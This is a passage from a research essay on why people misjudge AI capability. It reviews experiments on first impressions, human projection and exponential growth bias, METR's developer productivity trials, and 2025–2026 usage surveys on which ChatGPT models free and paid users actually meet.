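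Later experiments found that this primacy effect depends on the procedure. *Primacy Effects in Personality Impression Formation* (Anderson and Barrios, 1961) found it again with many other sets of adjectives. But the effect disappeared in *Effects of Concomitant Verbal Recall on Order Effects in Personality Impression Formation* (Anderson and Hubert, 1963), when participants were asked to recall the words as well as judge the person. In *Effect of Continuous Responding on the Order Effect in Personality Impression Formation* (Stewart, 1965), people gave a new rating after every word, and the latest words counted most. In a large replication, Nauts, Langner and colleagues (2014) repeated Asch's experiments on the words "warm" and "cold", but not the one on order.

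Results from urn experiments are similarly mixed. Benjamin lists several in which the earliest draws influenced the final belief more than the middle draws, and several in which the latest draws did. He knew of no experiment designed to measure both effects at once.

A first impression can therefore lead people to underrate or overrate AI, depending on how well the first system they tried performed. Experiments by Anderson and Hubert and by Stewart suggest that this impression should fade in people who attend to and rate each new result, as professional testers do, and last longer in those who form one overall opinion and seldom return to it. However, Asch's participants heard all six words within seconds, and the words described one unchanging person. AI users may know that the product has changed since they first tried it, which is a good reason to discount their first impression.

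Avoidance makes a bad first impression much harder to correct. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, observed this in a computer game with beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Good beans gave a player energy, bad ones took it away, and a player who ran out lost the game. Players chose whether to eat each bean and normally learned its value only by eating it.

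By the end, players recognised the bad beans better than the good ones. Their typical mistake was to believe that a good bean was bad, because they avoided beans they thought were bad and never found out otherwise. The difference disappeared among other participants, who saw the value of every bean whatever they chose. The game reproduced the hot-stove effect, and comparing the two groups shows that missing information caused it.

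Players also tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad if they looked somewhat like bad ones. Someone who had a poor experience with one chatbot might similarly avoid a new agent because both are called "AI". Of the effects in this section, avoidance most clearly predicts that people will underrate AI. Like the hot-stove model, this prediction assumes that users notice mistakes and that disappointed users stay away.

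### Evidence in a changing world

An urn's contents stay the same, so the first chip drawn is as informative as the twelfth. When the thing people are judging changes, old evidence loses value, and they must also decide whether a surprising result is a fluke or a sign of change. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Participants watched a series of red and blue balls drawn at first from a mostly red bin, though the source might later switch permanently to a mostly blue one. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch before each draw. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

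Suppose the chance of a switch is 20%, 90% of the balls in the red bin are red, and 90% of those in the blue bin are blue. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the source has switched is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the chance of a switch is only 2% and the bins are split 60 to 40, the same blue ball justifies a probability of only 3%. A person who focuses on the ball and neglects the setting might say 30% both times, which is much too low in the first case and much too high in the second.

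Massey and Wu found errors of this kind. People reacted too little when change was frequent and signals were clear, and too much when change was rare and signals were noisy. Augenblick and colleagues summarise the result as people giving too much weight to a signal's content relative to the environment that produces it. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*. Participants predicting sales changed their forecasts too much when demand was stable and too little when it was unstable.

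AI capability changes often, and in programming the signals are fairly clear because code either passes its tests or fails. The experiments therefore predict that people will be slow to recognise improvements in programming and will underrate AI there. The prediction is weaker for tasks such as personal advice, where quality is hard to judge and progress may be slower. In those tasks, a single good or bad answer could shift an opinion too far. Massey and Wu told participants how likely a change was, but the public has to guess how often AI improves, so some of people's slowness may come from not knowing the rate rather than from failing to use it.

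Giving an existing belief 88% of its proper weight, as in the earlier urn experiments, is an error if the urn is fixed. But if AI has improved since the belief was formed, discounting the old belief is reasonable, and a user who gave every past trial full weight would be slower to notice the improvement. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy argued in 1973 that conservatism in the laboratory might be a habit suited to real processes, which change over time and produce related observations. Benjamin considers this a fair concern but doubts that it explains all the laboratory errors, since people also make mistakes about coin flips, which they understand well.

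### Exponential growth bias

People who know AI is improving can still misjudge how far it has come if they have trouble with compound growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed participants an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger when growth was faster, and people with daily experience of growth processes did no better.

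Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured the bias in a representative sample of the US population, for *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They paid participants for accurate answers to questions about compound interest. In their model, a person who is told that something grows at a rate *i* per period expects it to multiply over *n* periods by

(1 + *αi*)^*n* + (1 − *α*) × *i* × *n*

When *α* is 1, this gives the correct compound growth. When *α* is 0, the person assumes that growth adds the same amount every period, as with simple interest. About a third of the sample were closest to this fully biased type, and people with more bias had saved less.

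The model shows when the bias matters for beliefs about AI. Suppose someone knows the length of tasks AI could do when they last looked and how quickly that length doubles, but extrapolates in a straight line. The table compares their estimate with the correct one, using METR's doubling time of about seven months and its more recent figure of about 3.6 months.

| Time since last look | Doubling time | Correct growth | Straight-line estimate |
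|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 months | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.6 months | 10 times | 4.3 times |
| 3 years | 7 months | 35 times | 6.1 times |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 1,024 times | 11 times |

Over one year at the slower rate, the bias causes only a small error, and a person who extrapolates badly is still much closer than one who assumes that AI has stood still. Over three years, or at the faster rate, the estimate falls far short. The bias should therefore lead people to underrate mainly the pace of AI progress. It should lead them to underrate present capability only if they extrapolate from an old impression of AI.

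This assumes that AI capability keeps growing exponentially and that people have a growth rate in mind. If progress slowed enough, a straight-line forecast could turn out right or too high. Many people have never seen a figure for AI progress, so they have no series of numbers to extend.

In forecasting experiments, people can also revise their beliefs too much. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that people forecasting economic and financial quantities mostly overreact to news. Overreaction is more common at long horizons, while underreaction is more common at short horizons and for persistent trends. If forecasts about AI follow the same pattern, a person could underestimate what the next model will do and, after one striking demonstration, expect far too much of AI in twenty years.

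## Experiments on how people judge AI from its answers

Someone who sees an AI system answer one question has to guess how it would do on others, and different answers can suggest opposite conclusions. ChatGPT, for example, passed an MBA exam in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Since 2023, several research teams have shown participants results from AI systems and measured what people concluded from them.

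Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people judge AI as they would judge another person, a tendency they called human projection. People who do this assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and likewise for easy tasks.

### A model of human projection

The model has two parts. The first describes how people judge each other. It assigns each person a single level of ability in a subject and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to score school tests.

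In such a model, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because able people almost never do, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Suppose a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong test-takers answer 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while weak ones answer 80% and 20% correctly. The table shows what an observer should believe after a single answer.

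| Observed answer | Chance that the test-taker is strong | Expected success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 40% |
| Easy question, wrong | 9% | 24% |
| Hard question, wrong | 33% | 33% |
| Easy question, right | 55% | 42% |
| Hard question, right | 75% | 50% |

Missing an easy question lowers the estimate of a test-taker's ability far more than missing a hard one. A weak test-taker is ten times as likely as a strong one to get an easy question wrong (20% against 2%), but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong (80% against 40%).

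The second part of the model applies this reasoning to AI:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for AI

When *λ* is 0, a person knows which tasks are hard for AI. When *λ* is 1, they rely entirely on what people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux derive *λ* from how much a person knows about AI. The vaguer that knowledge is, the more the person should rely on human difficulty as a first guess. They therefore do not call projection an error. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the mistakes projection causes, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

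### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths questions

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international maths test for schools. They gave the questions to adults online and defined a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 each question once. It got 82% right, while people got 67% right. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone answered correctly.

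Then 911 people each tried ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 did the same but judged a randomly chosen person instead of ChatGPT. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But its actual success rate hardly varied with difficulty, so they overrated it on the easiest questions, at about 90%, and underrated it on the hardest, at 65%. Asking only for an estimate of ChatGPT's overall score would have missed both errors.

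How hard a question is for people affected predictions about ChatGPT about half as strongly as predictions about people. Participants may have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only partly, or they may have treated it as a person who is very good at maths. The second explanation is supported by the participants with the highest opinion of human test-takers, whose predictions about people followed almost the same pattern as the predictions about ChatGPT.

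Participants also estimated how likely ChatGPT was to answer one hard question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and then estimated again. As the model implies, they lowered their estimates more after an easy failure than after a hard one, and raised them more after a hard success than after an easy one. The fitted results imply that the change in estimates differed by about 5 percentage points between the easiest and hardest failures, but by about 13 points between the easiest and hardest successes. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that impressive successes raise opinions of AI than that silly failures lower them. One possible reason for the difference is that participants were making predictions about a hard question, which resembles a hard success more than an easy failure.

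### Using AI for everything or nothing

Projection can also distort decisions about when to use AI. Suppose a firm believes in a single scale of ability and gives AI only its hard tasks. If AI does them better than the staff, the firm will conclude that AI must be better at the easy tasks too, and hand those over. If AI does them worse, the firm will conclude that AI is worse at everything and stop using it.

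Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be most profitable. It can always settle on not using AI at all, because it then sees no results that could change its mind. The hot-stove effect persists for the same reason, but it starts with a bad experience, which this firm doesn't need.

They tested part of this theory by having participants make 60 choices between a human and an AI to solve a maths problem. After each choice, participants saw whether the solver they picked had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

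The best choice was to use humans for easy problems and AI for hard ones, which would yield 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Using AI for everything would yield 13.2 and using humans for everything 10.1, so in this case refusing AI was a much bigger mistake than overusing it.

For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the other 58, it was a "black box" without human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

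The groups were small, and the second result depended on the instructions. In an earlier round with 309 people, overuse was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the later round Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level. The experiment supports the claim that a human-like design encourages people to generalise too far, but it does not show how often firms make the same mistake.

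In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux extend the theory to AI that improves over time. They find that projection first delays the use of AI and then leads to overuse. The success rates from the delegation study can illustrate this. Suppose AI steadily improves and is equally good at hard and easy tasks, which are equally common. A well-informed firm would give AI the hard tasks once its success rate passed 23%, and the easy ones once it passed 78%.

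A firm that projects fully tries to explain AI's results with one level of ability. In a standard version of the model, its estimate of that level depends only on AI's total number of successes. Staff succeed on 50.5% of tasks, so the firm thinks AI is less able than staff when AI's success rate is below that and more able when it is above. When AI's rate is between 23% and 50.5%, the firm withholds hard tasks that AI would do better than staff. When it is between 50.5% and 78%, a firm that uses AI gives it easy tasks that staff would do better.

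If people behave this way, the same person could underestimate AI at first and overestimate it later without changing how they reason. But the result in the appendix is mathematical, and no participant in the experiments watched an AI improve. Firms can also test AI on each kind of task separately, which would weaken the effect.

### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection on Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that people have checked. The answers are therefore sound, but Dewey sometimes picks one that answers a different question.

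Some misunderstandings look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers selected five pairs from real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers. Other parents had rated one answer in each pair as a more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

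The experiment involved 905 people who were parents or hoped to be. Each saw three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable for one group and unreasonable for the other. Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups after the useless answers, but it fell 80% more in the group that saw unreasonable ones. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 39% of those who had seen unreasonable answers, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

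The researchers also checked who went on to use Dewey in the next three weeks. The shares were 1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 people and 15. This result points the same way, but the numbers are too small to measure the effect precisely.

A person who confused car seats with baby food would seem incompetent, and participants drew a similar conclusion about Dewey, although most of its answers are very useful. The strange error may be safer for users because it is obvious, whereas a plausible answer to a slightly different question is easier to act on by mistake.

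### Which answers change people's minds

Projection suggests that people learn more from some answers than others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this across 79 kinds of task, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

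For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, should have little effect on what they expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs more likely to change beliefs and collected 18,972 examples. They trained a small language model on these examples to predict when a person would revise an estimate.

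For random pairs of questions, the fitted model predicted that people would revise their beliefs after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. The predictions also depended on the questions' difficulty. A correct answer to a basic question about colour had little predicted effect on beliefs about complex chemistry, but a wrong one had more. The model predicts how often beliefs change, not by how much. Right answers can still prompt most revisions in ordinary use. Someone who sees nine right answers for every wrong one would make about six times as many revisions after right answers as after wrong ones.

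Right answers can also mislead people. After seeing Llama 2 calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. The researchers compared eight language models by how well their answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted far more than right ones, it did slightly worse than all the smaller models, because seeing it answer correctly made people overconfident about its other answers.

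Earlier research on simpler software found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, but forgive a human adviser more readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. But in other studies, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's or failed to question it. Projection could help explain both results, since it makes people underestimate a system after some answers and overestimate it after others.

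However, a more recent experiment found little sign that easy failures are especially damaging. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

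More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen easy failures bid 23 cents and those who had seen hard failures bid 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Easy failures did lower people's general expectations of AI more than hard ones did, according to a questionnaire they filled in before and after the task.

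The effect may have been weak for two reasons. Participants saw ten results and a summary of them, so they knew how often the tool failed. The pattern was also easy to notice, and a person who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can still use it for complex ones. However, Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated, but the result fits the model of Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people who know the least about AI project the most.

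### Why a trivial failure weighs so much

A video of a chatbot miscounting letters combines several of these effects. Almost anyone can count the letters in a word, so viewers who project human difficulty onto AI may take the failure as a sign of very low ability. Wrong answers are also more likely than right ones to change beliefs, and viewers can check this one themselves. Unlike the participants who saw ten diagrams, they see one failure and no success rate.

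The missing success rate matters most. In the earlier table, one failure on an easy question cut the chance that a test-taker was strong from 50% to 9%. That calculation assumes that the observer saw a randomly chosen answer. Suppose instead that a million people each ask an AI system one easy question and share only the funniest mistakes. A strong system that gets 98% of these questions right will still make about 20,000 mistakes, and a weak one that gets 80% right will make about 200,000. Either system will produce enough mistakes for plenty of videos, so seeing one video is almost no evidence of whether the system is strong, and the chance that it is should stay close to 50%.

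A company's demonstration can mislead people in the same way. If the company made many attempts at a hard task and published the best one, viewers who treat it as typical will overrate the system. People may see more selected failures or more selected successes depending on whom they follow, so projection alone does not determine whether the public underrates AI.

A trivial failure matters to someone who wants an AI system to work without supervision, because a system that occasionally gets easy steps wrong may be unsuitable however well it does on hard ones. But such a failure does not mean the system must also be bad at the hard steps. Viewers may also be judging the wrong system, since some widely shared failures come from voice modes that run on older models.

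### People who expect too much

Before they see any results, people often expect AI to do better than they would. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did on average, and that the other person scored 0.8 points higher.

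The rest learned the true scores after each set. The researchers had chosen language models that were about as accurate as the human players, so accurate estimates would have been similar for both. People adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. They also expected skill in one topic to carry over to the others more for an AI than for a person.

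This is direct evidence that people overrated AI, but the experiment took place in January 2023, with models that Kelly and colleagues had selected for human-level scores. Current systems know far more trivia than most people, so a person who still expects AI to beat them by three questions out of 12 may now be right, or may be expecting too little.

### Developers who felt faster

People with experience using AI can misjudge it too. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

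*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) recounts a trial in which professional software developers took about 20% longer when they used recent AI, but believed it had sped them up. Even people who knew AI coding tools well had not foreseen a slowdown when METR collected predictions in advance. METR cautioned that the trial did not represent all software engineering, since the developers were working on projects they already knew well.

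METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust these figures. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. If the people who gained most from AI stayed away, the true speed-up was larger than the trial found. Becker and colleagues thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before,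 but considered their data very weak evidence of how much more.

Developers seem to have some sense of which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Their own estimates of the total gain are much larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the gain in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

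Part of the gap may arise because writing code is only one stage of making software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity more than they raised output. When developers used AI agents, their colleagues spent longer reviewing code and asked for more revisions. A developer who correctly notices finishing a piece of code sooner may therefore overestimate how much sooner the firm can use it.

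By late 2026 there was better evidence of large gains, at least in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

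The 2025 trial remains good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but it is poor evidence that AI slows programmers down today, because it tested tools from the first half of 2025. Someone who cites it in December 2026 to show a slowdown is relying on outdated evidence, as is someone who judges AI by an old chatbot.

### Findings that should outlast the models

Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete. ChatGPT 3.5's score of 82%, its failures on easy maths and GPT-4's poor match with people's expectations are facts about those models and shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

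The findings about human judgement are more likely to last, because they didn't require a particular model. People used human difficulty to predict AI performance, lost more confidence after strange errors than after understandable ones, and generalised from one success to tasks that only seemed similar. But projecting human difficulty onto AI does less harm the more closely AI's failures follow human difficulty. If future systems almost never failed at anything people find easy, this projection would mislead people much less.

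One form of projection should persist even if AI improves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. People tended to expect it to choose as they would. Because they had different preferences but were predicting the same AI response, they could not all be right, however good the AI was. The study tested predictions about what AI would choose rather than what it can do, so it supports the idea that projection will persist but doesn't show that people will keep underrating AI's abilities.

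It is unclear whether familiarity with AI reduces projection. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that experienced users projected their own preferences less or predicted GPT-4o more accurately. In the diagram experiment, by contrast, the greater penalty for easy failures appeared only among people who paid little attention to AI. The two studies measured different kinds of projection, and neither randomly assigned people to gain experience with AI. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating such measurements over time, because people may generalise differently as they learn what language models can do.

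## Usage records: which AI systems people meet

The participants in these experiments judged the system researchers showed them. In daily life, the system a person uses depends on their plan, the product they open and the default settings they keep. Surveys and usage records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most people's contact with AI was brief and on free plans, and that many could not tell which model had answered them.

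### When ChatGPT chose the model

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model usually had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router, software that sent each question either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower reasoning model. Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Willison (2025) thought the figures showed how few people had ever used the menu to switch from the older GPT-4o.

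Price was not the only obstacle. Plus subscribers had already paid for access to reasoning models, yet 93% of them did not use one on a typical day. The share using one then more than tripled within days, too quickly for most of them to have learned much about AI. The change of default probably explains most of the increase, although publicity around the launch may also have led people to experiment. Even afterwards, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus users did not use a reasoning model on a given day, though more of them would have used one at some point in a month.

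Four months later OpenAI removed the router from the free plan and from Go, its cheapest paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a report that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. These models also cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat. That preference is reasonable for a recipe or a quick fact, but it leaves people with little idea of what the slower models can do.

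Free users could still turn on reasoning manually, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave them a "Think" button for harder questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users but gave no figure for how many would use the button or had used reasoning before. Altman's figures remain the best guide, and the share of free users who used reasoning probably fell once the router was gone.

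### Who uses AI, how often and on which plan

In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI and found that 49% had not used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, 2026). Among those who had, a third used one on only a single day, and 62% had only one or two quick tasks for it even on their busiest day. Only 9% of the week's users, or less than 5% of all adults surveyed, had ever tried an agent that completed tasks on its own.

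| Service | Used it in the past week | Pay for a subscription | Have one through an employer or school |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| Google Gemini | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Grok | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Even if every subscriber used ChatGPT that week, fewer than a quarter of its weekly users had a paid plan. The share is smaller worldwide, at less than 6%. OpenAI's figures for February, cited in Digital Applied (2026), were 50 million paying subscribers and 900 million weekly users.

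A subscription is also weak evidence that someone uses strong AI. Copilot has the most subscribers in the table, and Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) suggests this is because Microsoft bundles it with its office software. Of the respondents with a paid ChatGPT plan, 30% were unsure which plan they had, and 25% said they had ChatGPT Pro. That 25% is surprisingly high for a plan that then cost $200 a month, so some of these respondents had probably confused the names.

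AI use grew quickly after March. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), a different poll, found in May that 65% of adults had used AI in the past week. PPC Land describes this as an increase of 36 million people in three months. That would put the SSRS figure for February at roughly half of adults, close to what Ipsos found in March, so the two polls may be consistent.

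Epoch AI and Ipsos polled another 2,015 adults on 9–11 October, in the first wave of a monthly tracker. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes in wording may affect comparisons with earlier waves. For example, the top answer for frequency is now "5 or more days" a week instead of six or seven, so more people would choose it even if nobody's habits had changed.

This growth weakens the claim that people judge AI by a version they tried years ago. Someone who began using AI almost daily in the summer of 2026 has recent experience, even if only with a free model. But in August about four in five adults still used AI less often or not at all.

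In the March survey, employed AI users with paid plans were more likely to use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks: 58% of those who paid for a plan themselves and 76% of those with an employer's plan did so, compared with 38% of free users. Epoch AI could not determine whether access to better tools led people to use AI at work or whether demanding work led them to get better tools. Half of those who used AI for work relied only on a personal subscription or had no subscription. In another Epoch AI survey, in July, 469 of 1,103 workers had used AI for work in the past week.

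Better-off people are more likely to use some of the stronger services. Epoch AI combined three surveys from March and April and found that 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 60% of ChatGPT's and 37% of Meta AI's. About half of US adults live in such households. But The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that only 6% of high earners used Claude and 44% used no AI.

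### What people ask

Karpathy's second explanation for the gap was that AI had improved most at work people never ask it to do. Usage studies from 2025 partly support him. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.8% of those non-work uses were requests for practical guidance and 24.4% were searches for information. The Information reported that coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use and 36.9% of Claude use.

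These figures understate technical use because many programmers work through separate tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks messages on individual plans up to September 2026 but leaves out Codex and accounts that organisations provide. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that technical work is probably moving to agents such as Codex. If the share of ChatGPT messages about programming fell, programmers might have switched to Codex rather than stopped using AI to program.

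Technical requests are also less rare among ordinary users than Karpathy implied. In the March survey, 37% of people who had used AI that week had at some time used it for technical work such as maths, data analysis or programming. Asking for one spreadsheet formula would count, so this doesn't show that they had seen what the best systems could do. The most common use, which 80% had tried, was looking up information or getting recommendations. Karpathy thought progress was hard to notice in this kind of use.

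### Free and paid plans in late 2026

The table compares ChatGPT's individual plans in October 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes. The Go and Plus prices are the ones OpenAI gave earlier in the year.

| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat | Models for longer tasks and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | No GPT-6.1 models |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | No GPT-6.1 models |
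| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Pro | $200 or $500 for the two larger versions | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra with the Pro option | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra; always-on agents in some countries |

Free users no longer wait long for a new generation of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers in April 2026, and NDTV reports that everyone got GPT-5.5 Instant the following month. Free users waited about a month for a GPT-5.6 model in ordinary chat. They got GPT-6 in chat a day after paying users did, although GPT-6 models had been available in other parts of ChatGPT since September.

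But free users get a smaller model of the same generation. Developers paid five times as much to use GPT-5.6 Sol as to use GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026), which helps explain why OpenAI could afford to offer Luna for free. Someone who mostly checks facts could use both for weeks without noticing a difference. In OpenAI's test of finance, medicine and law prompts, Luna gave about 38 flawed responses and Sol about 32 for every 100 from GPT-5.5 Instant.

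The gap is probably larger on harder tasks. The Decoder found an obvious difference in quality in its own tests, and noted that the Think button lets Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model. OpenAI's announcement compared Luna only with GPT-5.5 Instant, so it doesn't show which of the company's older flagship models Luna could match.

Better models are sometimes available to free users but easy to overlook. In July 2026, Axios reported that free and Go users could use GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, while their ordinary chats still ran on an older model. Someone on either plan who just opened ChatGPT and typed a question, as most people do, would have used the older model.

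### Weak models that people do not choose

People can also end up using a weaker model without choosing it. In the March survey, 18% of those who had used AI that week said that a service switched them to a less capable or slower version at least once a month. Another 25% were unsure whether this had happened. People who do not know they were switched may take the weaker model's mistakes as typical of the stronger one.

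The outdated voice mode that Willison noticed in April 2026 was an extreme case. OpenAI has since reduced the problem by letting ChatGPT Voice call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or reason about a harder question, a change announced on 9 September (OpenAI, 2026). Videos from the spring are therefore poor evidence about voice mode in December. The old model probably misled fewer people directly than its prominence on social media suggests, since in March only 15% of people who had used AI that week had ever had a voice conversation with it.

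More US adults meet AI in search results than in chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Southern (2026) in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 60% read Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, while 49% used chatbots. For some people, then, these summaries are the main example of AI they see. Google has to produce them almost instantly, so it cannot use a model that spends minutes on a problem.

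Surveys of use may miss much of this contact. In the Ipsos survey, 21% of adults reported using Gemini in the past week. Of the Gemini users who were asked how they had reached it, 47% said they had seen an AI summary or answer in Google Search. That is about 10% of adults, far below Pew's 60%. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who read the summaries do not count that as using Gemini.

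People who use a weak AI model may still be satisfied with it. The Decoder mentions an Anthropic study in which stronger models negotiated better prices, while users of weaker ones did not realise they were at a disadvantage. A buyer sees the price their own AI obtained but not the price a better one would have obtained. Satisfied users could therefore keep using a weak model and never learn that a stronger one would have served them better.

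The finding may not apply to tasks where users can check the result. A programmer whose code fails its tests knows that something is wrong, even without a stronger model for comparison. Users have much less evidence for judging how well a model handles advice or negotiation.

### Models the public cannot use

Some models are open only to approved users. Academic laboratories that want to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's system for life sciences research, must apply for a plan and then get separate approval for the model. Customers of OpenAI's code-scanning service can use another family of models, Daybreak Blue, only inside that service. A member of the public cannot test either one just by paying more.

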